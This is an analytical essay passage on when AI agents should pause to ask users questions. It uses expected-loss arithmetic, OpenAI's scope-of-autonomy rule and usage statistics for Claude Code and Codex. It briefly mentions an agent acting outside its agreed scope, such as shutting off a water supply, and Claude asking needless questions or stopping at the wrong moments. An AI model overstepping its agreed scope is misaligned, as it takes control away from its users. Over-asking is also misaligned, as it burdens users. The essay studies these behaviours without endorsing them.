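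One mistake can also repeat across many items. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The assistant should first offer to show the list of newsletters and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. If 300 emails each have a 0.5% chance of being one the user wants, deleting them all would lose 1.5 wanted emails on average. Asking about each email separately would take two and a half hours at half a minute each, but one question covers the whole batch.

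### Rules that require confirmation anyway

OpenAI says that an agent doing a task with several steps must have an agreed *scope of autonomy*, which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop to ask. The agent may not leave this scope without approval, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. The advice to weigh the harm of a mistake against the inconvenience of a question is only a guideline, which context can override, so the agent follows it only within the agreed scope.

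OpenAI's rule is stricter than adding a loss W for acting without permission, which would still let an agent shut off the water in the burst-pipe example. Under the rule, the agent would have to wait if its scope didn't cover the water supply. Even a well-written scope would cover only the emergencies someone had anticipated.

The case for such a rule is strongest when an agent's own estimates are unreliable. A confident but mistaken agent sees no value in the question that would correct it. Let m be the share of actions that the agent considers safe enough to take without asking but that are in fact wrong. If users always catch the error when asked, confirming every action prevents an average loss of mL and costs c. The fixed rule is better when

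mL > c, or m > c/L.

If a question takes half a minute and the file would take ten hours to rewrite, c/L is 1/1,200. The agent should then confirm every deletion it considers safe, unless it is wrong about fewer than one in 1,200 of them. For the file that the user can restore in two minutes, the agent should ask only if it is wrong more than a quarter of the time. A developer can estimate m from past mistakes, but the agent can't estimate it from its confidence in a single case.

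OpenAI makes a related argument for explicit policies in general, which is that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, what will happen to its output, or what safeguards exist elsewhere, and a written policy makes its behavior easier to predict. OpenAI adds that some policies make up for limits in a model's intelligence, a reason that is becoming less important. Missing context is harder to fix, because even a more intelligent agent won't know about a backup if nobody has told it.

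Fixed rules don't remove the need for judgment. An agent told to confirm only what goes beyond the request still has to decide what the request implies, and whatever makes it misread the request may make it get that wrong too. A spending limit or a list of permitted tools is safer in this respect because software can enforce it. OpenAI therefore recommends recording scopes in a structured form, with fields for the maximum cost and the latest time. It also requires a timer that stops the agent until someone approves a new scope.

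Agreeing on a scope first can also let the user reply once instead of being interrupted several times. For a business trip to London, OpenAI's example assistant lists the dates, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline in one message and asks for approval before it books anything.

Confirming every small step may also get users into the habit of approving everything, as OpenAI points out. If a user always says yes, the question is worthless. If users catch only half of the errors, the break-even rate for the ten-hour file doubles to one in 600. A needless question can therefore make later questions less useful, an effect that a model with a fixed c leaves out. Anthropic similarly argues against regulations requiring people to approve every action, because such rules would slow work down without necessarily making it safer.

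The models in Pochampally's tests followed explicit policies almost perfectly, but publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it in use. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, which usually describes behavior the company hopes to reach within about three months.

### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic examined how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing and running code. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but that increase was smaller. A Claude model classified the sessions because privacy rules prevented researchers from reading them.

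The theory predicts this direction because a complex request usually leaves more details to guess, which lowers p, and a misunderstanding can waste more work, which raises L. But a fixed confidence cutoff, which ignores the stakes, predicts it too, and even an agent that stopped at random would stop more often on tasks with more steps. Anthropic suggests that the pattern reflects some calibration. It also warns that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. Asking more often is not enough for calibration. If the agent misread complex requests ten times as often as simple ones, asking twice as often could still be far too little.

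Anthropic also sorted the reasons for stopping, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 user interruptions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. The table gives the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
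| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the first and third reasons for stopping, 48% of the total, are mainly about what the user wants. A request for a password isn't evidence that the agent is unsure of the user's intent, and a request for approval may be about permission alone. A count of all stops would therefore exaggerate how often the agent asks about intent.

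### From approving to interrupting

Users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%. The share of sessions in which users let it run without approving each action also rose with experience, from roughly 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to above 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced users may be replacing approvals with corrections, which would explain these trends. Suppose a turn has 20 actions and approving each takes three seconds, so approving them all takes one minute. If the user instead interrupts 9% of turns and spends five minutes each time, the average is 27 seconds per turn. Letting the agent run is then less work, as long as watching it takes little extra time and the user can undo its mistakes. REVOIR makes the same comparison between asking first and accepting a correction later. But Claude Code requires approval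 by default, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting, and experienced users may also give it harder tasks.

An interruption doesn't always mean that the agent misunderstood. If 32% of interruptions supply context or corrections at every level of experience, interruptions of this kind occur in about 1.6% of new users' turns and 2.9% of experienced users' turns. The true error rate could be much higher, because users can also correct the work after a turn ends or miss a mistake.

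Anthropic analyzed a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, the service that lets other companies build on its models. Humans appeared to have some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes mislabeled calls with no human involvement as having some. Only 0.8% of all calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

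Those few calls may still account for most of the possible damage. Suppose an irreversible mistake wastes 600 minutes, any other mistake wastes two, and a mistake is equally likely on every call. The 0.8% then accounts for about 71% of the expected loss. An agent could handle nearly every call well and still do badly on the ones where asking matters most. Anthropic could analyze API calls only one at a time, so it couldn't trace whether an agent had asked a question several steps before an irreversible action.

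### Larger tasks for Codex

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. They compared people with personal accounts, people with organizational accounts, and OpenAI staff. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than 30 minutes. The share was 70.2% for requests of more than an hour and 25.6% for requests of more than eight hours. A model estimated these times, and the sample was 0.1% of individual users who allow training on their requests, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

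These figures measure how much work people have handed over to Codex, not how often it asks about that work. They also don't show how common such large requests are. Someone who made 30 requests, each with a 1% chance of being an eight-hour task, would have a 26% chance of making at least one eight-hour request.

Larger tasks can make an early question more valuable. But if a task would take a person eight hours and the agent can redo it in ten minutes while the user does something else, the loss from a mistake may be small. The loss is larger if the user discovers the error only after relying on the result. Axios reports that people who aren't software developers are the fastest-growing group of Codex users. They may find it harder to spot mistakes in code, which would weaken the case for acting first and waiting for a correction.

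### What the logs would need to record

Usage records can show whether agents ask more as tasks become harder and whether users change how they supervise them. Judging whether a particular question was worth asking also requires some measure of the agent's belief, the stakes and the burden on the user. If the number of questions doubles, the agent's confidence p may have fallen, the stakes L may have risen, users may have become easier to reach, or the agent may be asking too much.

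Developers could fill some of these gaps by having the agent record its best guess and its confidence in it before asking each question. The share of replies that differ from the guess would estimate 1 − p for cases where the agent asked. For harmless tasks, developers could also have the agent ask at random when it would normally proceed, to find out how often it is confidently wrong. That rate would give m in the rule for fixed confirmations. The burden of a question is harder to measure, because a user who replies after twenty minutes may have been thinking hard about the question or may have been away.
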